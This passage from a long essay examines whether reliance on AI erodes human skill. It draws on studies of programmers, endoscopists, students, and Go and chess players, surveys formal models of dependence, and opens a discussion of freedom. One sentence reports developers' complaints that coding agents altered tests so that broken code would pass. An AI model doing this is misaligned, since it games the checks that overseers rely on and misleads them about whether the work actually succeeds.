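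A junior developer who sees the problem may not be free to avoid it. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) cites a study in which junior developers swung between relying on AI too much and cautiously avoiding it, and their employers' policies mattered more than their own preferences. In the job-board survey, 67 per cent of respondents said AI tools had increased the pressure on them to be productive. A developer who spends two days fixing a bug to learn from it will look slow beside a colleague whose AI agent fixes a similar one in a morning.

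### Is writing code going the way of assembly language?

One of Balepur's students asked what the point was of learning all this when AI could build it. Many professionals share this doubt and compare writing code by hand to writing assembly language, in which the programmer writes out each processor instruction. Programmers wrote a lot of assembly language until good compilers could translate languages such as C into those instructions. Very few programmers today mind that most of them could not write a useful program in assembly language.

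In *Is the craft dead?*, Hanselman (2026), who has coded for a living for 35 years, thinks AI is one more change like the move from assembly language to C, or the habit of copying answers from the website Stack Overflow. Malouf considers the same argument but thinks this change goes much deeper.

Hanselman is surely right that programmers no longer need some of what they used to know. There is little reason to remember the exact punctuation of a Java program when an agent reliably gets it right, and Shen and Tamkin left code-writing out of their quiz for much the same reason. Malouf may rarely need the skill he found he had lost.

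A programmer who writes in C decides exactly what the program will do, and the compiler only translates it. A person who asks an agent to "let customers cancel their orders" has not decided whether customers can cancel after the parcel has shipped, or who pays for the return. The agent will pick an answer or ask, and somebody has to understand the question. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) lists setting precise requirements, understanding whole systems and designing them among the skills that engineers increasingly need.

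Programmers also check AI-written code more than they check a compiler's output. Compilers have so few bugs that hardly anyone reads the instructions they produce. Only 4 per cent of the job board's respondents said they trusted AI-written code completely, and 59 per cent said they always checked it. Karpathy warned in January that agents made the subtle conceptual mistakes of a hasty junior developer. Some developers have complained online that agents changed the tests so that broken code would pass.

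Agents have improved a lot since then. They now often finish jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, and they can review each other's work. As a result, reading code line by line will probably become less important. *Skills for the future software profession* (Roychoudhury, Kang and Ray, 2026) reports on two meetings of researchers and practitioners who expected verification and validation to matter more. Verification means checking that a program meets its specification, and validation means checking that the specification is what people actually needed. Machines can take over much of the verification, but validation depends on knowing the business.

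The best reason for programmers to keep some of their old skills is that they may have to repair code when agents fail. Malouf describes agents that follow a wrong idea until the code is too tangled for them to fix. A start-up can throw the program away and begin again, but a company with billions of lines of code cannot. Agents should fail this way less often as they improve, but the people who have to step in will be out of practice and will face problems that the agent could not solve. Debugging was also the skill in which the AI users in Shen and Tamkin's experiment fell furthest behind.

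Balepur and colleagues found some direct evidence that knowing how to program still helps. Among the students who used the agent, those who already knew more about web programming understood their code much better than the novices did, though their games were no better. An employer who looked only at the finished games would have had no reason to prefer the more knowledgeable students.

A few hundred thousand specialists might preserve the skill of coding by hand even if most programmers lost it, just as people who write compilers, design chips or look for security holes have preserved assembly language. Society would then still have the skill, but that would not help an ordinary programmer whose coding agent stopped working.

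The comparison with assembly language is about whether programmers will miss the skill, not whether they will keep it. Hanselman could be right that they won't, but they would still be unable to work without the tool. C programmers who forgot assembly language came to depend on a compiler, but they usually had a copy on their own computer that kept working whatever happened to the company that made it. Most programmers who forget how to write C will depend on an agent that runs on somebody else's computers, and they will have to keep paying for it.

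## Evidence from medicine, study and games

Nobody has tested experienced programmers before and after a year or two with agents, but two research teams have done something similar with doctors. Both studied colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer if left in place. The detection rate is the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one growth, and patients of doctors with high rates are less likely to get bowel cancer later. AI systems can help by marking anything on the screen that looks like a polyp.

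### Polish doctors on days without AI

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that started using AI in late 2021. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years' experience. The centres used AI on some days and not on others, and the researchers compared the days without it with the three months before it was introduced. The doctors found an adenoma or cancer in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent of 648 examinations done without it afterwards. If nothing had changed, a gap this large would appear by chance less than one time in a hundred.

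The two groups consisted of different patients. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, who have more adenomas. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result. However, more than a third of the examinations had no recorded reason, so the groups may have differed in ways that nobody could adjust for.

The doctors were also busier. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 in about the same length of time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that tiredness or lack of time could explain the fall in the detection rate. The rate on days with AI was 25.3 per cent,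 also below the old rate, though that difference could be due to chance. Overwork might have lowered the rate on all days, with the AI making up part of the loss. But the figures would look much the same if the doctors had become less careful because they expected the AI to help.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* repeats another objection, that other measures did not fall significantly, but this is weaker than it sounds. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, by about the same proportion as the detection rate, but it varies more between patients, so the result is less certain. The number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, stayed the same, but they were too rare for the study to rule out a moderate change.

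Osmani also doubted that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. The number of examinations supports his doubt. The doctors did 648 without AI in the second period, not many fewer than before, so they had hardly stopped practising. If AI caused the fall, it probably did so by making them look less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues suggest something similar, and cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they had AI.

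In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offered a more favourable explanation, which they called "skill reallocation". Doctors with AI might spend less effort spotting polyps and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about the polyps they find. This makes no difference to a patient whose adenoma is missed, but a doctor who has stopped concentrating on spotting polyps can start again much sooner than one who has forgotten how to recognise them.

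### Norwegian doctors after the AI had gone

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. Neither group's unaided detection rate changed significantly.

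| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| Examinations analysed | 1,443, all without AI | 5,013, including 1,739 with AI |
| When the later unaided examinations took place | On days without AI, in months when the doctors also used it | After the doctors had stopped using AI |
| What counted | Any adenoma or cancer | Any polyp at least 5 mm across, judged by eye |
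| Unaided rate before and after AI | 28.4%, then 22.4% | Experienced: 28.3%, then 27.2%; less experienced: 31.9%, then 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' performance fell because they were still using AI on other days, and that such an effect may disappear once the AI is gone. This fits the idea that AI changes habits of attention more than skill. But the Norwegian doctors may have had less reason to rely on AI, and doctors who ignore it are unlikely to lose much skill. The experienced ones found no more polyps with it (26.7 per cent) than without it, and some doctors found its sound signal disturbing.

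The less experienced doctors did better with AI, at 39.5 per cent, but their later unaided results are hard to interpret. They were still learning, and on average about 17 months passed between their first unaided examinations and their last, so ordinary practice could have hidden a loss of skill caused by the AI. Some also did very few examinations in the last stage, one of them only 14.

### How much 32 doctors can show

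Thousands of examinations give a fairly precise picture of the doctors who took part, but other doctors may respond to AI differently. The experienced Norwegians' rates at the start ranged from 11.6 to 37.3 per cent. By the end, three of the six had improved and three had worsened, so replacing a few of them could have changed the result. Even for these six, the margin of error runs from roughly 23 to 31 per cent. A moderate loss of skill is still possible, though probably not quite as large as the fall in Poland.

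Most of the Polish doctors got worse and only four improved, but the size of the fall depended heavily on a few people. The five women's rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent. The men's fall could easily be chance. Doctors with unusually high rates often score closer to the average next time, with or without AI. That could explain why the best doctors fell furthest, but not why the whole group's average fell.

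The studies suggest that AI may make some doctors less attentive while they are using it regularly, but they provide little evidence of a lasting loss of skill. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, classes the Polish result as a signal that needs further testing. Replying to letters about their study, Budzyń and two of his co-authors similarly described it as a source of hypotheses and called for proper trials. Neither study lasted long enough to show what happens to doctors who use AI for ten years, or to trainees who have never worked without it.

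### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

Experiments on students and paid volunteers are easier to control. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised trials with a total of 1,222 people. Some participants had an AI assistant, GPT-5, for the first part of a session, while the others worked alone. The assistant had the answers in advance and gave them on request. In the fraction trials, participants then lost the assistant without warning, and everyone tried the same three problems unaided. The reading trial also ended with three unaided questions. Each session lasted about 13 to 15 minutes, and participants had the AI for only part of that time.

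| Trial | People recruited | Solved: after AI | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: after AI | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 354 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 667 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 201 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerated the effect. Liu and colleagues left out people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI who were bad at fractions could pass this test by copying its answers. In the second trial, the researchers fixed this by giving a short test before anyone had AI. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in how often people skipped problems could have been due to chance.

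The participants did not lose their knowledge of fractions within fifteen minutes. About half of the gap in the first trial came from extra skipping, and participants had little reason to persist because their pay did not depend on how many problems they solved. Liu and colleagues suggest that people find ordinary effort more tiresome after seeing answers appear in seconds. The group without AI had also just practised on 11 or 12 similar problems, while anyone who copied the answers had not.

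In the repeated fraction trial, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who never had AI. Shen and Tamkin found a similar pattern among programmers learning Trio. But the participants chose how to use the assistant, and the 12 per cent who said they had not used it did best, solving 89 per cent. They were probably keener or more able to begin with, since leaving the assistant unused can't have taught them fractions.

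The trials show that using AI briefly can reduce both effort and unaided performance immediately afterwards. Nobody tested the participants the next day, so the effect may wear off overnight or build up in people who use AI every day.

### A tutor that gives hints

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested whether the design of the assistant matters in a trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. Pupils could not choose which assistant they used. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints, and some with only their textbook and notes. The trial took place in about fifty classrooms in the autumn of 2023, over four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Each session ended with an exam that pupils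 took without help.

Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better than the textbook group on the practice problems but 17 per cent worse on the exam. If the textbook group had averaged 60 marks on the exam, for example, these pupils would have averaged about 50. They didn't think they had learned any less. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that many of them asked the chatbot for solutions and copied them.

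Pupils with the hint-giving tutor did 127 per cent better than the textbook group on the practice problems, but about the same on the exam. So the tutor version removed most of the harm without teaching pupils any more mathematics than the textbook group learned. Teachers also helped design the tutor, so the trial can't show how much of the difference came from the hints alone.

The pupils were learning or revising the material, so the ordinary chatbot mainly kept their skills from forming. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, even high achievers who used AI were too optimistic about their learning. A pupil who gets every practice problem right has no obvious reason to switch to a less helpful tutor.

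### Go and chess

Professional players of the board game Go have improved since computers overtook them. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin and colleagues compared more than 5.8 million moves made by professionals between 1950 and 2021 with the moves a superhuman program would have chosen. Players made clearly better decisions after such programs appeared. They also tried more moves that nobody had recorded before, and these were better than the new moves of earlier years.

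Professionals can't consult a program during a tournament game, so the study measured unaided performance. Shin and colleagues also tested whether players had only memorised the computer's usual openings, and concluded that memory was not the whole explanation.

Chess players had the same experience earlier. *Life Cycle Patterns of Cognitive Performance over the Long Run* (Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners, 2020) studied more than 24,000 professional games played between 1890 and 2014. According to the science news site Scimex, it found that performance rose most steeply in the 1990s, when chess programs for home computers became widely available, with especially strong improvement among players under 20. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, 2024) examined 11.6 million decisions by elite players and found mostly steady improvement over four decades. It is therefore uncertain how much of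 the improvement came from computers, especially since players could also find stronger opponents online and many started serious training younger. Neither study suggests that elite players lost skill when machines became better than them.

### Why players keep practising

Hospitals want their doctors to find polyps, but would welcome a machine that found all of them. Chess is different because the player's effort is the purpose. The philosopher Bernard Suits described playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Someone who lets a computer choose the moves has removed the obstacle and is no longer really playing. People still run marathons for much the same reason, although a car would be faster.

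Players also learn from competition what they can do alone. A chess player who studies with a program but never thinks for herself will discover the problem when she loses at her next tournament. The Finnish accountants had no such test, so they went two years without noticing what they had forgotten.

People who care about a skill may still stop using it. Lee Sedol said after his defeat that he needed to study more, but he retired in 2019, partly because he could never be the best while unbeatable programs existed. The studies of Go and chess also cover professionals, who have prizes and reputations to protect, and don't show whether casual players gave up.

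Employers can test people without the machine, as tournaments do. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule regular practice with the AI off and to measure doctors' performance separately with and without it. This would give doctors a professional reason to keep a skill they don't particularly enjoy. Hospitals would have to accept some slower or less accurate work, or pay for practice on a simulator.

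### What predicts a loss

The best evidence concerns whether the person or the tool does the effortful part of a task. Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned pupils to an assistant that gave answers or one that gave hints, and only the pupils with the answer-giving assistant did clearly worse on the exam. Studies of calculators, which are mostly reassuring, fit this pattern.

The evidence about unaided practice is less direct. Go professionals, who regularly play without help, improved, while airline pilots forgot navigation procedures they no longer practised. But the Polish doctors kept working without AI and still found fewer adenomas. Either something else caused the fall, or regular practice is not enough to maintain skill if people pay less attention while practising.

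Caring about a skill probably helps people keep it too, but no study here tested this separately. Go players care about the game and practise a lot, so it is hard to tell which protects their skill.

Programmers who leave the hard part to an agent and rarely work without one are therefore at risk of losing their skills. Some love writing code and will carry on for pleasure, as people do with chess. But programmers are less likely to practise duller skills, such as tracing a fault through somebody else's program, unless their employers give them time.

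## When lost skills make dependence hard to reverse

At first, programmers who give an agent the hard part of the job can take it back whenever they like. This gets harder as their skill fades, because they have to relearn the work or do it slowly and badly for a while. The difficulty is an unusual kind of switching cost. Changing to a new system is normally hardest at the start, when people have to buy equipment and learn to use it. An AI tool can take very little money or effort to adopt, but giving it up can be very hard and gets harder with use.

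### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose that a person's skill, s, runs from 0 (none) to 1 (expert), and that p is the share of the work they do unaided. In each period, their skill changes by:

0.3·p·s(1 − s) − 0.1·(1 − p)·s

The first part is what they gain from practice. It is largest in the middle of the range, because beginners have little to build on and experts have little left to learn. The second part is what they forget, which depends on how much of the work they hand over. If p stays the same, skill settles where the two parts cancel out, at 1 − (1 − p)/(3p), or at zero if that is negative:

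| Share of work done unaided | Skill settles at |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 40% | 0.5 |
| 30% | 0.22 |
| 25% or less | 0 |

This person can keep two-thirds of the skill while handing over half the work, but will keep none of it if they hand over three-quarters.

Now suppose an expert hands over everything for a while and then goes back to doing all the work unaided. The longer they have relied on the tool, the longer they need to recover:

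| Periods of full reliance | Skill left | Periods of practice to get back to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.59 | 6 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 9 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 14 |
| 40 | 0.01 | 23 |

In practice, p tends to fall as skill falls, because people are more likely to use a tool for work they do badly. The simplest way to include this is to set p equal to s, so that an expert does all the work unaided and someone with a skill of 0.4 does 40 per cent of it unaided. Skill then changes by s(1 − s)(0.3s − 0.1) in each period, which is positive if s is above one-third and negative if it is below. Someone who starts at 0.35 eventually becomes an expert, while someone who starts at 0.32 ends up with no skill at all. Both outcomes are stable, because a person near either one tends to move closer to it.

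### How better AI can make people less skilled

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, analyse a fuller version of this feedback. In their model, people compare their own results with the AI's and delegate more if the AI does better. Let D be the share of work they delegate and a the AI's skill. Then:

ds/dt = s(1 − s)[(1 − D)(1 − s) − F·D·s]

dD/dt = k·D(1 − D)[(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

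F sets how fast people forget compared with how fast they learn, and k sets how quickly they change their habits. The squared terms measure errors, so people delegate more whenever the AI is more skilled than they are. If D were fixed, everyone would settle at the same level of skill. Because D responds to results, people end up either fully skilled without AI or unskilled and delegating everything, depending on where they start.

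The line between these outcomes passes through the point where the person is as good as the AI and delegates a share of (1 − a)/(1 − a + F·a). With F = 2, someone who matches an AI of skill 0.5 will lose their skill if they start by delegating more than a third of their work. For someone who matches an AI of skill 0.9, the threshold is about 5 per cent. Huang and Vishnoi prove that better AI never makes the low-skill outcome less likely, and that almost any starting point leads to it if the AI is good enough. People have to practise for longer before they can beat a better AI, and until then they have a reason to delegate more.

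They also prove that someone who starts out worse than the AI will eventually perform worse with it than if they had never had it, even if it helped at first. This result depends on their assumptions that practice alone makes everyone perfect and that the AI never becomes perfect. If the AI is better than any human, as chess programs are, people who delegate everything lose their skill but still get better results.

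*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) shows that more AI assistance can lower a workforce's overall output even while raising output at every given level of skill, because people make less effort and fewer of them become highly skilled.

### Giving up before the skill comes back

People may stay with AI even when they could eventually do better without it. In Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, work done without AI is worth s and work done with AI is worth b, whoever does it. People who work unaided gain skill at a rate of L(1 − s), and people who use AI lose it at a rate of F·s. From time to time, each person looks at somebody else and is more likely to copy them if they are doing better. The share of people using AI, x, changes according to:

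dx/dt = R·k·x(1 − x)(b − m)

R is how often people reconsider, k is how strongly they respond to results, and m is the average skill of those who still work without AI.

A population of experts, whose work is worth 1, takes up AI only if b is above 1. If nobody lost any skill, they would all go back as soon as b fell below 1. But once they have lost their skill, b has to fall much further, to roughly:

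r/(1 + r), where r = 2L/R

If people can relearn about a fifth of what they lack between one decision and the next, r is 0.4 and b has to fall to about 0.3. At b = 0.6, everyone therefore keeps using AI, even though each of them would eventually do work worth 1 without it. Anyone who tries to work without AI starts with almost no skill and usually returns to it before recovering. Their colleagues see poor results and have little reason to copy them. In Arthur's lock-in, people stay with a technology because others use it, whereas here their own lost skill also makes it hard to leave.

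Lambiotte found that whether a population can go back depends on how fast people relearn skills, not how fast they forget them. In simulations where people respond strongly to results, doubling the relearning rate raises the point of return from 0.32 to 0.49. However, faster forgetting makes it easier to become dependent. At b = 0.6, the tipping point is 71 per cent of people using AI if they forget slowly, but 48 per cent if they forget four times as fast.

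Temporarily low prices can also have permanent effects. Lambiotte simulated a period of low prices by raising b from 0.6 to 1.2, then returning it to 0.6. If people reconsidered about once a week, 15 weeks of low prices did no lasting damage, but after 17 weeks the population kept relying on AI. This result is not a forecast, because Lambiotte did not fit the model to any data.

Who still has the skill also matters. Two populations with the same number of AI users and the same average skill can end up in opposite states, one dependent on AI and the other not. In one set of simulations, skill was about three times as effective at bringing people back to unaided work when it belonged to someone who still worked without AI. An expert who uses AI all day gradually loses the skill, and colleagues never see what that expert could do alone.

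Widespread use can make AI less attractive if everyone's work starts to look the same. Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026) include this effect in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* and find that it can stop a population from getting locked into dependence on AI. If AI produced more varied work, people would be less likely to go back to working without it.

### Is there a cliff edge?

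Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, claim that human skill collapses suddenly once AI gets good enough. Their equations are:

ds/dt = L(s + ε)(1 − s)(1 − D) − F·s·D

dD/dt = D(1 − D)[k(a − s) + g·D]

The first formula is the one from the illustration with a small extra term, ε, which lets people with no skill start learning. In the second, g measures how much people delegate because others do. Park and colleagues simulated 100 people with AI of different abilities, where a = 1 means as good as a human expert. Average skill stayed above 0.80 when a was below 0.80, but dropped to 0.59 at a = 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. They place the threshold at about 0.85 and calculate from four benchmarks that GPT-4 reached it in March 2023. The name comes from ecology, where a richer food supply can destabilise a population of predators and prey.

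Park and colleagues admit that the evidence supports their forgetting rates but not the threshold, which nobody has observed. Their equation gives little support to their claim that a society that delegated a skill for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover it. Relearning from zero is very slow at first but speeds up as skill returns. With the illustration's rates and their value of ε (0.01), a person with no skill would get back to 0.9 after about 24 periods of unaided work. In their tests, cutting ε from 0.25 to 0.01 made recovery take only 2.8 times as long.

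In this model, people stay unskilled because they keep delegating while the AI is available. Lambiotte's population stays dependent for much the same reason. If the AI disappeared, people in both models would relearn their skills, though they might suffer badly in the meantime.

### How much skill will an employer pay for?

An employer can look further ahead than a worker who only compares today's results. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model a firm whose AI is better than its workers but sometimes fails. The firm chooses h, the share of the work that goes through the worker. If q is the chance that the AI fails, a worker's skill in the next period is:

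s + (1 − q)[h(L·q + F) − F](a − s)

Workers learn most from an AI that usually works but fails often enough to give them practice. To keep their skill from falling, h must be at least F/(L·q + F), where q is the AI's failure rate. With L = 0.5 and F = 0.3, h must be at least 57 per cent of the work if the AI fails 45 per cent of the time, 86 per cent if it fails 10 per cent of the time, and 98 per cent if it fails 1 per cent of the time.

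Workers need more involvement in the work to keep their skill just as the firm has less reason to pay for that involvement. If workers can't leave, the firm values their skill only for when the AI fails, so it involves them less as it expects fewer failures. It mostly involves the least skilled, who have the most to learn and are cheapest to bring up to a useful standard. If workers can move to a rival, the firm may also try to attract them with chances to learn, which can shift its attention to the more skilled.

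The formula leaves out simulators, where workers can practise for failures that rarely happen. With a good simulator, a firm could keep its workers ready without giving them most of the daily work.

### Knowledge collapse

A society can lose knowledge without anyone forgetting anything, if each generation learns less than the last. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, distinguish general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. A doctor needs both, and studying produces both. But the doctor is rewarded mainly for treating the patient, while adding to general knowledge mostly benefits other people. Economists call this a *learning externality*. People study less than would be best for everyone because they ignore what others would gain.

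In simplified notation, let X be the stock of general knowledge, e the effort each person makes to learn, and T the accuracy of the AI's advice on particular cases. A person's payoff is:

G(X)·[A + B·G(Y)] − e^c/c, where Y = Y₀ + u·e + T

G is the chance of being close enough to the truth, and Y measures what the person knows about the case. A and B set how much the two kinds of knowledge are worth, and the last term of the payoff is the cost of effort. Knowledge of the case is worthless without general knowledge. The next generation inherits:

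X′ = 1 / [V + 1/(X + v·N·e)]

N is the number of people who share what they learn, v is how much each person's effort adds, and V is how fast the world changes and makes old knowledge out of date.

More accurate AI advice helps people today, but it gives them less reason to make an effort, so the next generation inherits less general knowledge, which makes effort even less rewarding. If a 1 per cent fall in the reward for effort cuts effort by less than 4 per cent, general knowledge falls as AI improves but settles above zero. If it cuts effort by more than 4 per cent, a society that starts with too little general knowledge will lose all of it, and once AI advice passes a certain accuracy, a society will lose all of it however much it starts with. As in Henrich's model, a larger community that shares its knowledge is safer.

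Nobody has measured this response for learning. Four is high, since most estimates of how much working hours respond to pay are below one, though students might respond more strongly than workers.

Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could cap the accuracy of AI advice by adding random noise to it. If general knowledge had already fallen too far, the regulator would first suppress the advice until people had rebuilt that knowledge. But the best cap may be close to the level of accuracy at which general knowledge collapses. In very large communities at risk of such a collapse, the best cap approaches a limit above 80 per cent of that level, so a regulator who overestimated the collapse point by a quarter could cause the collapse. The calculation counts only average welfare in the very long run, so it ignores any harm from a temporary ban, however long the ban lasts. Patients who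 got worse treatment during the ban would not be compensated.

The basic model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. This is already wrong in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check whether a new result is correct. When Acemoglu and colleagues let AI contribute, general knowledge no longer falls to zero, but it can still settle at a low level. More accurate personal advice still reduces general knowledge.

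In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that everyone in the model is identical and lives for one period. Real societies have older people who teach and maintain standards because they care about their students or their reputation. AI that gives good personal advice does not remove those motives. Robbins compares these older people to grandmothers in foraging societies, who keep providing for their families after they can no longer have children. Adding even a few such people to the model has the same mathematical effect as letting AI contribute, so knowledge can't fall to zero.

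This is a good objection to predictions of total collapse, but a weaker one to predictions of a long decline. Today's older experts learned their trade when beginners had to do the work themselves. If young doctors and programmers learn much less, they will have less to pass on when they are old.

### Relearning and other things nobody has measured

Most of these models use rates chosen for convenience. Park and colleagues estimated their rates of forgetting, but from a single result in each field. Their rates imply that a doctor relying fully on AI would lose half of the ability to find adenomas in about eight months, a driver would lose half of their spatial memory in about six years, and a pilot would lose half of certain thinking skills in about 29 years. Frigerio and colleagues, by contrast, cite research that implies half-lives of weeks to months for unused cognitive skills.

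The individual estimates are also doubtful. The Polish doctors may have found fewer adenomas because they were busier or less attentive. Park and colleagues based their estimate of a 30 per cent loss for drivers on a correlation between GPS use and memory, which cannot show how much anyone lost. For pilots, they treated a 38 per cent failure rate on a test as a 38 per cent loss of skill in the average pilot.

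They also fitted their first equation to school mathematics scores from 15 countries, using internet access to represent delegation. The equation fitted closely, but many other things changed in those countries between 2003 and 2022. The exercise could not test the threshold because it took the amount of delegation from the data instead of letting delegation respond to skill.

The two stable outcomes depend on how quickly people delegate more as their own skill falls, but nobody seems to have measured this. Huang and Vishnoi suggest recording how much work people delegate and regularly giving them randomly chosen tasks to do alone. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues write in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) that irreversible decline caused by AI "remains a modeling hypothesis".

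The models probably exaggerate how hard it is for former experts to return. They treat someone whose skill has fallen to 0.2 exactly like a beginner who has just reached 0.2. But people usually relearn things faster than they first learned them. The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus showed this in 1885 by memorising lists of meaningless syllables. A month later he could recall very little, yet he needed about a fifth less time to learn them again. A profession is much more complex than a list of syllables. The Finnish accountants did recover their skills with help, but we don't know how much faster a programmer would relearn theirs after ten years with agents.

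Faster relearning would make Lambiotte's population more likely to go back, but it would not help anyone with an unformed skill.

### What if the tool never fails?

Few people worry that they can't make fire with sticks, because matches are cheap and nearly always work. If AI became equally dependable, losing the skills it replaces might matter just as little.

Before AI reaches that point, though, making it more reliable can do more harm. If the AI fails on a share q of jobs, and a worker with skill s takes over each time, the average loss per job is q(1 − s). When the AI fails on 5 per cent of jobs and the worker has a skill of 0.8, 1 per cent of the work is lost. If the AI improves until it fails on only 2 per cent of jobs, but the worker has lost all skill, the loss doubles to 2 per cent. With the worker still unskilled, the loss falls to half a per cent once the AI fails on only one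 job in 200.

Average error rates are a poor guide when failures happen all at once. A hospital can cope with one bad answer in 200 if the errors are spread over a month, but a network failure that stops the AI for a day affects every patient who needs it that day. Keeping some human skill insures against rare failures like this, and people reasonably disagree about how much to keep.

A tool that never breaks down can still become expensive, or its owner can withdraw it. Someone who has lost the skill it replaced will then accept a higher price, as Ann would for a coat once she could hardly sew. So perfect reliability would remove the need for a fallback during breakdowns, but it would not restore the person's ability to do without the tool.

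### Keeping skills on purpose

Some employers already make people practise without AI. Singh and colleagues mention institutions that require staff to handle a minimum number of cases before they get access to AI, or to commit to a judgement before they consult it. The oil company Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem themselves before using AI. Requiring experience first is a sensible way to help new staff develop skills, but it does little for experienced staff, who need regular work without the tool to maintain theirs.

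Park and colleagues simulated people who had an AI of skill 0.9 but were required to do some tasks without it. Doing a fifth of all tasks unaided raised their average skill from 0.16 to 0.31. The researchers describe this as keeping 92 per cent more capability, but 0.31 is still low. People had to do 40 per cent of their tasks unaided to keep more than half of full skill. In a real job, a few well-chosen exercises might preserve more skill than a fixed share of ordinary work, since much of that work is easy and teaches experienced people nothing.

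Aviation has tried a voluntary approach. Park and colleagues cite two notices from the Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator, recommending that pilots do more manual flying when their workload is low, but airlines can ignore this advice. The notices may also target the wrong skill, since the pilots in Casner and colleagues' simulator had more trouble with navigation than with handling the aircraft. Steering by hand while the computer plans the route would give pilots little practice at navigating.

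The US Naval Academy dropped celestial navigation in the late 1990s and brought it back in 2015 with only about three hours of teaching, which is too little to make anybody a good navigator. But the Academy did not have to rediscover the skill, because merchant ship officers still had to learn it under an international convention. Three hours may also be enough to show a young officer what a sextant can do and where to find someone who can use one properly.

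## What freedom means and what dependence does to it

A naval officer who never learned to use a sextant may be lost when the satellite signal fails, though nobody stopped them from learning. Accounts of freedom differ on whether this officer is less free than one who can steer by the stars, or only less capable. The argument's fourth premise, that losing a way out makes people less free, is therefore true on some accounts and false on others.

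### Berlin's open doors

The best-known account treats freedom as *non-interference*. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin (1958) called people free to the extent that nobody obstructs what they could otherwise do. He later compared this to having doors open, whether or not a person wants to go through them.

Only other people can take this kind of freedom away. Berlin thought it would be eccentric to call somebody enslaved because they couldn't jump ten feet in the air, or because they were blind and couldn't read. A man who can't afford a loaf of bread may be as unable to get one as if the law forbade it, but Berlin would call him unfree only if other people had arranged things, intentionally or not, so that he was poor and they were not. So two people can agree that a man can't afford bread but disagree about whether he is unfree, because they disagree about why he is poor.

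Berlin contrasted this with *positive* freedom, being one's own master. He distrusted the idea because rulers had often coerced people in the name of what their "true" selves wanted. But a similar idea underlies Green's worry about people who choose goals and leave the rest to machines. Green adds that recommendations and nudges could shape the goals too. This might happen without anyone blocking a person's options.

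### Counting ways to live

Some economists have tried to measure freedom by the *option set*, which is all the courses of action or ways of life open to a person. Pattanaik and Xu (2016), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, first published in 1990, started from three assumptions:

1. People with only one option have no choice, so they are all equally free, whatever the option is.
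2. Two options give more freedom than either of them alone.
3. If two people gain the same new option, the one who was freer before is still freer, and if they were equal they are still equal.

Anyone who accepts all three assumptions must rank people's freedom only by how many options they have. A person who can only farm and a person who can only teach are equally free by the first assumption. If both also gain the option of sailing, they remain equally free by the third, so a choice between farming and sailing gives as much freedom as a choice between teaching and sailing. Repeating this step shows that any two options give as much freedom as any other two, and the second assumption ranks two options above one. The same reasoning works for larger numbers.

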